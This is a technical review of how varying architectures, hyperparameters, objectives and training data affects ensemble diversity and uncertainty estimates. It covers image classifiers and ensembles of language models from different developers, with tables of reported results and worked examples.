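Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) explain in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* why two obvious ways of choosing architectures for an ensemble can fail. The ten best individual networks may all have similar designs, so combining them would be little different from using a deep ensemble. If the designs are picked at random, many may be weak. Trying every combination is impractical because one of the two collections of architectures they used contains 15,625 designs, which can form about 636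 billion sets of three, and the other contains about $10^{18}$ designs.

### Training a pool and choosing from it

The usual solution is to train a pool of varied networks separately, record their predictions on validation data that none of them trained on, and then build the ensemble greedily. The ensemble starts with the network that has the lowest validation loss. Each step then adds whichever network gives the lowest loss when its predictions are averaged with those of the networks already chosen. Caruana and colleagues introduced this kind of selection in 2004.

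Suppose the pool contains three networks and there are two validation images. The table shows the probability each network gives to the true class.

| Network | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.511 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.539 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.655 |

Greedy selection starts with A. Adding B would raise the loss to 0.525, because B fails on the same image as A and does slightly worse than A on the other. Adding C instead lowers the loss to 0.471, although C is the weakest network in the pool. Choosing the two networks that perform best individually would have given A and B.

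The selection itself takes little compute because it only averages stored predictions. Choosing 10 networks from 400 takes 3,955 such averages, while checking every possible set would take about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$. However, greedy selection can miss the best set. For instance, it always includes the best single network, even if two others would make a better pair.

Zaidi and colleagues found little sign that choosing among so many combinations overfits the validation data. Their ensembles had almost the same test loss when they used a tenth of that data. None of the seven other selection rules they tried did better than the greedy one. Weighted averages made almost no difference, since the best weights were nearly equal. A bonus for disagreement helped slightly with one kind of pool, if they tuned the size of the bonus, and seemed to do harm with the other.

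### Neural Ensemble Search

Zaidi and colleagues call their method Neural Ensemble Search. In their larger collection of architectures, every network is a stack of small repeated blocks called cells. Each cell is a graph of operations, such as pooling and convolutions of different sizes, and the search varies both the operations and the connections between them. All networks in an experiment share the same training procedure, so they differ only in architecture and random seed.

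The simpler version of the method fills the pool with randomly drawn architectures. The other version uses evolution:

1. Train 50 random architectures as the starting population.
2. Select an ensemble of ten from the population greedily, and pick one of its members at random as a parent.
3. Change one operation or connection in the parent's architecture, and train the new network.
4. Add the new network to the population, remove the oldest one, and return to step 2.

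The pool consists of every network trained during the search, including those no longer in the population. Ordinary evolutionary search chooses the best single network in a random sample as the parent. Choosing the parent from an ensemble instead favours architectures that are useful in combination. Each step is small, since networks one step apart turned out to perform similarly and make similar predictions.

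*SQUAD*, a 2026 paper on ensembles that can stop computing early, describes a successor method from 2022 that samples architectures by explicitly trading off their estimated accuracy against how much they differ from each other.

Zaidi and colleagues compared their ensembles with three deep ensembles. Two each used a published architecture, AmoebaNet in one and DARTS in the other. The third used the best architecture from a random search that trained as many networks as their own method (400 for the CIFAR datasets and 200 for Tiny ImageNet). CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of slightly larger pictures. The table shows the classification error of ten-network ensembles on ordinary test images and on images with the heaviest of five levels of distortion.

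| Test images | Deep ensemble, AmoebaNet / DARTS | Deep ensemble, best from random search | Mixed, random pool | Mixed, evolved pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.7% / 10.0% | 10.8% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 42.7% / 42.9% | 41.1% | 38.0% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.6% / 30.9% | 33.2% | 30.7% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100, distorted | 68.5% / 68.5% | 64.3% | 62.4% | 61.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.5% / 39.1% | 37.5% | 37.4% | 37.0% |
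| Tiny ImageNet, distorted | 71.7% / 71.6% | 70.5% | 69.9% | 70.2% |

On ordinary images, the mixed ensembles beat the best deep ensemble by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, and on Tiny ImageNet the confidence intervals overlap. The mixed ensembles also had lower NLL on all three datasets and up to 40% lower ECE on CIFAR-10. The networks were small, and those for CIFAR were trained without the usual random cropping and flipping, which helps explain the high error rates. With larger networks, the mixed ensembles still tended to match or beat the others, but Zaidi and colleagues say they would need more runs to be sure.

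On CIFAR-10, the evolved mixed ensemble did better than the random-search deep ensemble because its members were more varied, and better than the AmoebaNet ensemble because its members were stronger. The random-search ensemble had stronger members than the mixed one, with an average NLL of 0.438 against 0.493, but they disagreed less, even relative to their error rate. The AmoebaNet networks disagreed about as much as the mixed ensemble's members but were weaker, with an average NLL of 0.552.

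### A fairer rival under dataset shift

The largest gains in the table are on distorted images, where the method had an advantage over two of the three deep ensembles. Zaidi and colleagues trained every network on clean images, but they selected the method's ensemble members using distorted validation images. They used four kinds of distortion for validation and fifteen others for testing, but some were similar. The validation set included Gaussian blur and speckle noise, and the test set included defocus blur and Gaussian noise. Two of the deep ensembles used published architectures, while Zaidi and colleagues chose the third's architecture using the same distorted validation images.

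The effect is clearest in the smaller collection of 15,625 architectures. Its creators had already trained each architecture with three seeds, so Zaidi and colleagues could build a deep ensemble of three networks from the best architecture in the collection, judged by ordinary validation loss.

| Test images | Deep ensemble, best architecture | Deep ensemble, chosen on the same data as the mixed ones | Mixed, random pool | Mixed, evolved pool |
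|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.2% | 7.8% | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10, moderate distortion | 27.1% | 28.3% | 22.0% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10, heavy distortion | 46.3% | 37.1% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.4% | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-100, heavy distortion | 69.9% | 64.5% | 59.7% | 60.0% |

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the deep ensemble of the best architecture performed best. Under heavy distortion, it was 13.8 points worse than the mixed ensemble built from a random pool. Choosing the deep ensemble's architecture on distorted images makes the comparison fairer and reduces the mixed ensemble's advantage to 4.6 points.

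That correction does not explain all of the mixed ensembles' advantage. Under moderate distortion, choosing on distorted images didn't help the deep ensemble, and the mixed ensembles led by about 6 points. They also led by about 3 points on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, where no distorted data was used. The benefit of mixing therefore depends a good deal on the task, since the same collection of architectures produced both a small loss and a clear gain.

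### Is it the variety or the selection?

Greedy selection gives a mixed ensemble another advantage. It picks networks that are already trained, so the ensemble can benefit from a lucky seed as well as a good architecture. Building a deep ensemble normally involves retraining the chosen architecture with new seeds, which loses the benefit of the lucky one. Zaidi and colleagues saw this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. When they retrained the architecture with the lowest validation loss, the new networks were worse, because part of the first result came from the seed.

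They therefore applied the same greedy selection to deep ensembles, choosing members from a pool of networks that shared one optimized architecture but had different random starts. This consistently improved the deep ensembles on Tiny ImageNet, but both versions of Neural Ensemble Search still beat the strongest one when each method trained 400 networks in total, including those used to choose the deep ensemble's architecture. The evolutionary version also beat it with only 200. The gain thus comes partly from selection and partly from variety in architecture.

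In a further experiment, Zaidi and colleagues compared pools of networks that differed in training settings (learning rate and weight decay strength), in depth and width, or in cell design. They used greedy selection to choose the members of each mixed ensemble, with distorted validation images when the test images were distorted. The deep ensemble used the DARTS architecture without this selection. Every ensemble had ten members.

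| Test images | Deep ensemble | Different settings | Different depth and width | Different cells, random pool | Different cells, evolved pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.2% | 8.1% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10, heavy distortion | 43.3% | 40.8% | 42.1% | 38.1% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.8% | 28.1% | 28.8% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-100, heavy distortion | 68.4% | 67.2% | 67.9% | 61.3% | 60.7% |

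The kind of variety among ensemble members hardly matters on undistorted images, though the ensemble with different settings did best on CIFAR-100. Under heavy distortion, varying the cells helped far more than varying the settings or the size. Distorted validation data cannot explain this difference, because the other mixed ensembles also used it.

Another possible explanation is that a pool with many kinds of cell may contain a few designs that withstand distortion unusually well, which greedy selection would find. In that case, a deep ensemble of one such design might do just as well. The random-search deep ensemble in the main experiment tests this, since Zaidi and colleagues chose its architecture for low loss on distorted images. It was 3.7 points behind the evolved ensemble on heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images and 2.9 points behind on CIFAR-100. Individual designs that withstand distortion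 well seem to explain some, but not all, of the large gaps in the table. Zaidi and colleagues describe the comparison of different kinds of variety as preliminary.

### Varying settings and seeds together

Changing the settings is easier than changing the architecture, because engineers usually try many settings anyway and discard all but the best network. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, make use of these runs. They call the result a hyper-deep ensemble. To build one with $K$ members:

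1. Train networks with many random settings.
2. Select up to $K$ of them greedily by validation loss.
3. Retrain each selected setting with $K$ different seeds.
4. Select the final ensemble greedily from these networks.

The networks in step 3 form a grid, with settings along one side and seeds along the other. A deep ensemble takes all its members from one setting. Step 4 can select networks from anywhere in the grid, including from a single setting, so it produces a deep ensemble if varying the settings does not lower the validation loss. It can also select the same network more than once, which gives that network more weight.

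For their larger experiments, Wenzel and colleagues varied seven settings, six for the strength of weight decay in different parts of the network and one for label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly less than full probability to the labelled class. The deep ensemble used the best combination from the same random search of 100. Each ensemble had four members, and the table gives the NLL.

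| Network and data | One network | Deep ensemble | Hyper-deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.262 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 1.178 | 0.971 | 0.925 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.811 | 0.661 | 0.652 |

Most of the improvement comes from having an ensemble at all. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, averaging over seeds lowered the NLL by 0.207, and varying the settings lowered it by another 0.046. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.2%. For Wide ResNet-28-10, a much larger network, averaging over seeds lowered the NLL by 0.150, and varying the settings lowered it by only another 0.009. On CIFAR-10, varying the settings added almost nothing.

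Experiments with smaller networks separate the effects of settings and seeds. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, three members with different seeds had an average NLL of 2.334. Three members with different settings and the same starting weights had 2.259, and varying both gave 2.211. These averages vary a lot between repetitions, so Wenzel and colleagues compared the methods in pairs matched by network type, dataset and which settings were tuned. The hyper-deep ensemble, which varies both settings and seeds, had a highly significant lead over the deep ensemble in NLL and accuracy. Its lead in NLL over the ensemble that varied only the settings was significant with five members but not with three. None of the differences in ECE were significant.

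The retraining in step 3 also mattered little. When Wenzel and colleagues spent the same number of training runs on a larger random search and selected the ensemble directly from it, the results were nearly as good. They suggest that one can skip the retraining if the search is large enough. They also confirmed that greedy selection works better than taking the networks with the best individual scores.

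Part of the gain may come from protection against a poor choice of settings. A random search can select a setting that looks best by chance, and a deep ensemble then uses it in every member. Even a setting that is best for one network may be wrong for an ensemble, as Fredsgaard and Schmidt found for the temperature and the stopping time. Wenzel and colleagues did not include a deep ensemble whose settings had been tuned for the whole ensemble, which would be a stronger baseline.

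Wenzel and colleagues' ensembles all had similar average accuracy on distorted CIFAR-10 images, whereas Zaidi and colleagues had found large gains under distortion. The results may differ because Wenzel and colleagues varied only regularization and did not select ensemble members on distorted images.

### Varying everything, and looking at the gaps

None of these measures isolates epistemic uncertainty, because error and NLL depend only on the averaged prediction. *AutoDEUQ* (Egele, Lusch and colleagues, 2021) examined the disagreement between ensemble members on a problem with a known gap in the data. The data were 400 noisy points from the curve $y = 2\sin x$, half with $x$ between −30 and −20 and half with $x$ between 20 and 30. The curve goes through more than six full waves in the gap, where there are no data points. Good ensemble members should agree near the data and disagree in the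 gap.

Their method searches over architectures and settings together, using evolution to propose the architectures and a statistical model of earlier results to propose the settings. They trained a pool of 500 networks and greedily selected five, then repeated the procedure with parts of the search switched off.

| What varied in the pool | Disagreement in the gap |
|---|---|
| Architecture and settings | Grew away from the data and peaked near the middle |
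| Architecture only | Poor |
| Settings only | Poor |
| Random start only | Poor |

Training a hand-tuned network 500 times, changing only the random initialization, did not capture epistemic uncertainty well. Egele and colleagues suggest that the problem was so simple that every run learned a similar function. The two pools that varied only one factor estimated the noise well, but their predictions still varied too little in the gap.

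The search method also mattered. A purely random pool gave the worst uncertainty estimates, and the ensemble selected from it had the least varied architectures. The pool was diverse, but it contained so few good networks that the greedy step had little to choose from. Zaidi and colleagues had much more success with random pools, probably because they drew from collections of architectures that experts had designed so that most members work reasonably well. Egele and colleagues' search, by contrast, included learning rates that differed by a factor of a thousand.

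More variety was not always better. Egele and colleagues judged from plots that the search method with the most varied architectures gave too much uncertainty in the gap between the two ranges with data. They could have checked this numerically. A network that predicted zero throughout the gap would have a mean squared error of 2, which gives a rough scale for the right amount of uncertainty. The validation data came only from the two ranges, so any disagreement in the gap was a side effect of choosing networks that worked well together elsewhere.

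The method also had a better NLL than the 2017 deep ensembles on eight of the ten standard regression datasets. That comparison is weak evidence about the benefit of mixing architectures, because Egele and colleagues copied the older figures from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, whose networks had one hidden layer and no architecture search. On the energy dataset, for example, the RMSE fell from 2.09 to 0.39, far more than one would expect from combining different networks, so most of that gain probably came from better individual networks.

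### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Zaidi and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 ensembles on random noise and photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The entropy of the averaged prediction was higher for mixed ensembles than for deep ensembles on the noise, but there was no clear difference on the house numbers. The noise result is only weak evidence that mixed ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty better, because entropy measures total uncertainty and random noise is an easy case.

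Wenzel and colleagues used the averaged prediction's confidence to separate familiar images from foreign ones. The table gives the AUROC for ensembles of four.

| Familiar images | Foreign images | Deep ensemble | Hyper-deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.972 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.816 | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.796 | 0.787 |

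Varying the settings helped slightly when the out-of-distribution images resembled the in-distribution ones and hurt slightly when they did not. Neither group reported how well disagreement among the members would have performed on its own.

### Few direct comparisons since 2025

Few comparisons from 2025 and 2026 directly test the epistemic part of uncertainty. General benchmarks of uncertainty methods tend to include only ensembles whose members share one design. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library with a benchmark, trains one image architecture with three seeds. *probly* (2026) builds its ensemble from copies of one model with different starting weights. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to settle in the same low-loss region, where they are too similar for an ensemble of them to improve much on a single model.

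Engineers build mixed pools for practical work. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a system that detects diseases in chest X-rays using 14 networks that differ in architecture, loss function and seed. The title uses the term "deep ensemble", although the pool is heterogeneous. The pool was built because Monte Carlo dropout performed poorly, so the project was not designed to test whether the mixture beats a single architecture with different seeds.

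The most direct evidence comes from a text classifier. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) attaches several small prediction modules, called heads, to one pretrained language model and scores the epistemic and aleatoric estimates separately. Five heads that differed in dropout rate and in the size of their LoRA additions to the model's weights gave a better epistemic score than fifteen with identical settings. With identical settings, the heads' predictions converged and the epistemic signal weakened, while the aleatoric estimate stayed stable. The result supports mixing settings when ensemble members share most of their weights, but it may not carry over to networks trained separately from scratch, which differ more to begin with.

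It is easier to make an ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty larger than to make it more accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) compares four ways to make ensemble members differ, including resampling the patients, penalizing similarity and using dropout. Resampling produced the most varied internal representations. It also gave the highest share of epistemic uncertainty for two of three biomarkers, and the researchers chose it for that reason. But a higher share shows only that the members disagreed more. Nobody knows the correct share for these patients, and resampling can raise disagreement by giving each network less data.

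*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* measures a language model's uncertainty by adding the disagreement between five models from different companies to the inconsistency of one model's own answers. To keep the comparison fair, the combined score used two answers from each of the five models, and the ordinary single-model score used ten answers from one model. The combined score was better on average at separating wrong answers from right ones on all the tasks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, its AUROC was 0.15 higher.

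The added term, disagreement between models, was most useful when a model confidently repeated a wrong answer, because other models often gave different answers. On its own, though, this disagreement was sometimes a worse guide than one model's inconsistency. It worked best on tasks where the models mostly got the same questions right. On a summarization task, where many answers are acceptable, the models could disagree without any of them being wrong.

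These results compare mixing companies' models with repeatedly sampling a single model, so they do not show that mixing is better than training one model several times. The gain was also larger when the second model was bigger and more capable, so some of it may come from a strong model exposing a weak one's mistakes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider diverse ensembles promising for large language models because ensembles capture a growing share of epistemic uncertainty as models get larger. But the five models above all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they may share errors caused by limited capacity, which their disagreement would not reveal.

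Agreement between different models can also be misleading. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) cites evidence that different language models often choose the same wrong answer. It also traces part of the pattern in their errors on multiple-choice questions to a preference for particular answer letters, which is unrelated to what the models know about the subject.

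## How much members differ when architecture, objective or data change

Zaidi and colleagues varied the architecture and Wenzel and colleagues varied the settings, but the networks within each ensemble learned from the same labelled images with much the same objective. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared models that differed in more ways. They collected 82 ImageNet classifiers and paired them with one base model, a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy. Their main comparison used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that a pair's advantage would come from differences between its members and not from a stronger second member.

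### From a new seed to new training data

For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. If both models have accuracy $a$ and this share is $e$, the correlation between their errors is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{e}{2a(1-a)}.$$

The correlation between two models' errors is 1 if the models fail on the same images and 0 if their errors are independent. The table shows this correlation for eight of the pairs, calculated from the published figures.

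| What differs from the base model | Second model | Its accuracy | Only one model right | Accuracy of the pair | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 8.5% | 77.3% | 0.76 |
| Settings | ResNet-50, other learning rate and weight decay | 76.4% | 8.6% | 77.5% | 0.76 |
| Architecture | EfficientNet-B0 | 76.9% | 11.4% | 78.7% | 0.68 |
| Architecture | ViT-B/16 | 74.6% | 14.7% | 78.9% | 0.60 |
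| Objective | SimCLR | 75.6% | 12.8% | 78.4% | 0.65 |
| Data | ViT-S/16, trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 77.9% | 12.5% | 79.7% | 0.65 |
| Objective and data | CLIP-S, final layer fitted on ImageNet | 75.7% | 16.9% | 80.4% | 0.54 |
| Objective and data | ALIGN, no training on ImageNet | 75.5% | 23.0% | 83.4% | 0.37 |

SimCLR learns to match two altered versions of the same image. CLIP and ALIGN learn to match images with their captions, so they can classify an image by comparing it with the class names.

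Across the 17 architectures, the share of images that only one model got right averaged 11.7%, and the pair's accuracy averaged 78.6%. Changing only the architecture therefore moved both measures about a fifth of the way from their values with a second seed to their values with ALIGN. Changing the settings had even less effect. Extreme settings raised the share to as much as 11.3%, but they also weakened the second model, and that pair did slightly worse than two models that differed only in seed.

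Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that errors become less correlated as the difference between models moves from seed to settings, architecture, objective and finally training data. The evidence for the objective's place in this order is thin, because only two models had a different objective but the same data, and their shares (12.5% and 12.8%) lie within the range for architectures (10.3% to 14.7%). The share for ViT-S/16, which had more labelled data, also lies within that range. The largest differences all come from CLIP and ALIGN, which differ in both objective and data.

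Part of ALIGN's difference from the base model also came from never having trained on ImageNet's labels. Fitting a final layer for it on ImageNet raised its accuracy to 84.7% and its error correlation with the base model from 0.37 to about 0.48.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, a 2024 study of 64 vision models, gives the objective more weight. But it compared the models' internal representations, and in a small check by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, similarity of representations was a poor guide to similarity of errors.

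The models trained on different data also had different strengths. CLIP-S was more confident than the base model on human-made objects, and the base model was more confident on animals and other natural subjects. Each tended to be more confident where it alone was right, so averaging often favoured the correct answer. Two models that differed only in random seed showed hardly any such pattern. Models with different architectures showed some, but their differences in confidence did not follow groups of classes.

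These results concern accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The study did not test whether disagreement between members identifies reducible error, but it cites work on skin images in which mixing objectives and datasets improved performance on out-of-distribution inputs.

### What a weak member does to disagreement

A sufficiently different member can help an ensemble even if it is much weaker. Adding a version of CLIP with 63% accuracy raised the base model's accuracy to about 78%, more than adding a second seed did. But averaging the base model with much stronger models lowered the accuracy of one from 88.3% to 87.5% and of another from 90.2% to 89.0%.

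The members of a deep ensemble are equally good samples of what the training procedure produces, because before training there is no reason to trust one seed more than another. It therefore makes sense to weight them equally and use their plain variance to estimate uncertainty. Models with different architectures or data are not interchangeable in this way, so a weak one can cause the misleading disagreement described earlier.

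Suppose an ensemble has two strong members, A and B, and a weak member C that has learned nothing and always outputs 0.5. The table gives their probabilities for the true class on two inputs, with the variance summed over both classes.

| Input | A | B | C | Variance, A and B only | Variance, equal weights | Variance, weights 45%, 45%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.036 |
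| Hard | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.080 | 0.058 | 0.074 |

A and B agree on the easy input and disagree on the hard one, as they should. Adding C with equal weight makes the easy input look more uncertain than the hard one, because C differs most from A and B where they are confident. A user would then send the easy input to a human expert before the hard one. Giving C a weight of 10% restores the right order, although the easy input still gets some spurious uncertainty.

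Poor calibration can have the same effect even when all members are equally accurate. Suppose two members rank every input identically, but the second produces raw scores three times as large. The first might give a class a probability of 0.73 and the second 0.95, and they would disagree only because their scores differ in scale.

### Matching, calibrating and weighting the members

One remedy is to admit only members of similar accuracy, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did. This excludes models like C, but also weak models that would have been useful. Members with similar accuracy can still differ in how reliable they are on a given input, as CLIP-S and the base model do.

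Temperature scaling corrects differences in confidence between models. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had to calibrate every model to get the best results from their ensembles. Models trained on ImageNet needed temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7. ALIGN, used without ImageNet training, needed 0.3, which multiplies its raw scores by more than three. After calibration, equal weights were optimal or nearly so for the pairs they examined. Using different weights for natural and human-made classes helped the pair with CLIP-S classify fewer than 15 more images correctly out of 50,000.

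Temperature scaling cannot fix a member whose predictions carry too little information about the class, so such a member needs a smaller weight in the ensemble. C, for example, always predicts 0.5. Its predictions are already perfectly calibrated if the two classes are equally common, and no temperature changes them.

With weights $w_m$ that add up to one and $\bar p = \sum_m w_m p_m$, the earlier split of uncertainty becomes

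$$H(\bar p) = \sum_m w_m H(p_m) + \sum_m w_m \sum_c p_{m,c}\ln\frac{p_{m,c}}{\bar p_c}.$$

The last term is the weighted disagreement, which equals the earlier mutual information when the weights are equal. *CoE* (2026) applies this split to language models after grouping answers with the same meaning. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* recommends weights proportional to each model's credibility given the data, and equal weights only if the models have comparable validation losses.

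Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, learn the weights from questions with known answers. They adapt a method that decision theorists use to combine the forecasts of human experts. For each subject, they compute $s_m$, the average logarithm of the probability that model $m$ gave to the right answers, and set

$$w_m = \frac{e^{\tau s_m}}{\sum_k e^{\tau s_k}}.$$

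A larger $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the best model. With the usual setting of $\tau = 1$, three models with NLLs of 0.605, 0.778 and 1.151 would get weights of 41%, 35% and 24%.

The method was tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten answer options, using 20% of the questions to set the weights. One panel contained three leading commercial models, and the other contained those three plus four more of varying ability. Each model stated its own probabilities for the options.

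| Panel | Best single model, accuracy / NLL | Equal weights, accuracy / NLL | Learned weights, accuracy / NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 87.8% / 0.605 | 86.0% / 0.516 | 88.0% / 0.485 |
| Seven models | 88.0% / 0.601 | 83.8% / 0.636 | 87.8% / 0.558 |

With equal weights, the four extra models lowered accuracy by about two points. Learned weights recovered most of that loss, but the combination was only as accurate as the best single model. Its advantage was in its probabilities, since with seven models it was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model.

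All these remedies need labelled data that the members have not trained on. A temperature can be fitted with little data because it is one number per model, but weights for each subject need more. In the seven-model panel, accuracy rose from 85.9% with five questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty. Zheng and Zhang warn that the weights may not generalize if these questions differ from the ones the panel later answers. This matters especially for epistemic uncertainty, because people most want to measure it on inputs unlike the validation data.

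Weights that give the best predictions may also be wrong for measuring uncertainty. If one model is slightly better than the rest and $\tau$ is very large, that model gets nearly all the weight. The weighted disagreement then approaches zero on every input, including those where equally plausible models give different answers.

### Language models from different developers

An ensemble of language models from different companies requires no new training, but large comparisons show that the models' mistakes are strongly correlated. The results with CLIP and ALIGN might suggest that their mistakes would be very different.

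*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but an ensemble cannot average away the shared errors that tempting options cause.

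On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised the rate of matching errors between two models by about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. Even two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

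Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They compute the agreement from the models' full probabilities. In a simplified case with four options and fully confident answers, two models with 90% accuracy would agree on 81.3% of questions by chance, and two with 60% accuracy on 41.3%. If both pairs actually agree on 90% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.46 for the accurate pair and 0.83 for the other.

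Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models were more similar to each other. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that using a different architecture may not be enough to reverse it.

Three studies measured how much it helps to combine models from different families, meaning different developers or lines of development. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 commercial and open models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers called probes to read the judgments from the models' internal activations.

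| Test | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones*, questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The tasks differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row. In every row, mixing families lowers the correlation, but most of it remains.

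Gorbett and colleagues also show why this reduction prevents few shared errors. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$F = e_1e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

With error rates of 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces $F$ from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. In the experiments, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 8.9% when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another type of probe, mixing families increased this share from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though it lowered the correlation. Choosing a more accurate model can therefore matter more than choosing one from another family.

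Correlation also limits what a larger panel can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that $k$ equally correlated models are worth is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the panel's nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best model. On a second dataset, the panel was 6.5 percentage points less accurate than the best model. Established vote-weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters.

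*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of 15 models, gives an extreme case of shared errors. A vote of the models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Chen likewise found that combining models rarely beats the best single model, unless something in the question indicates which model to trust. But when the models were of similar quality, a mixed ensemble did better than repeated answers from one model.

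### Disagreement between language models as a warning

Disagreement between models is a poor measure of uncertainty when they give the same wrong answer. In an expanded pool of 67 models, Chen found that every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Voting could not solve those problems, but because the answers were open-ended, the models could still fail in different ways, and their disagreement would then be a useful warning. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, so models that all fail are more likely to choose the same one. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so agreement was informative but much weaker evidence than it would have been from nine independent models.

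*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* also tests whether disagreement between models helps decide when to abstain. On HotpotQA, refusing the most uncertain fifth of questions gave an accuracy of 66.2% on the rest when the score measured only the inconsistency of one model's answers. Adding disagreement between models raised this to 69.2%. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 70.2% with the combined score, 69.0% with inconsistency alone and 61.8% with disagreement alone. Comparing a 7-billion-parameter model with a single model less than half its size still improved the detection of the larger model's errors.

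A cheaper method needs only one answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, let a second model read the first model's answer and measure how surprising it is. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) to a question $x$, the score is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_{\text{second}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

The score is 2 if the second model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. The check takes little computation because the second model doesn't generate any text.

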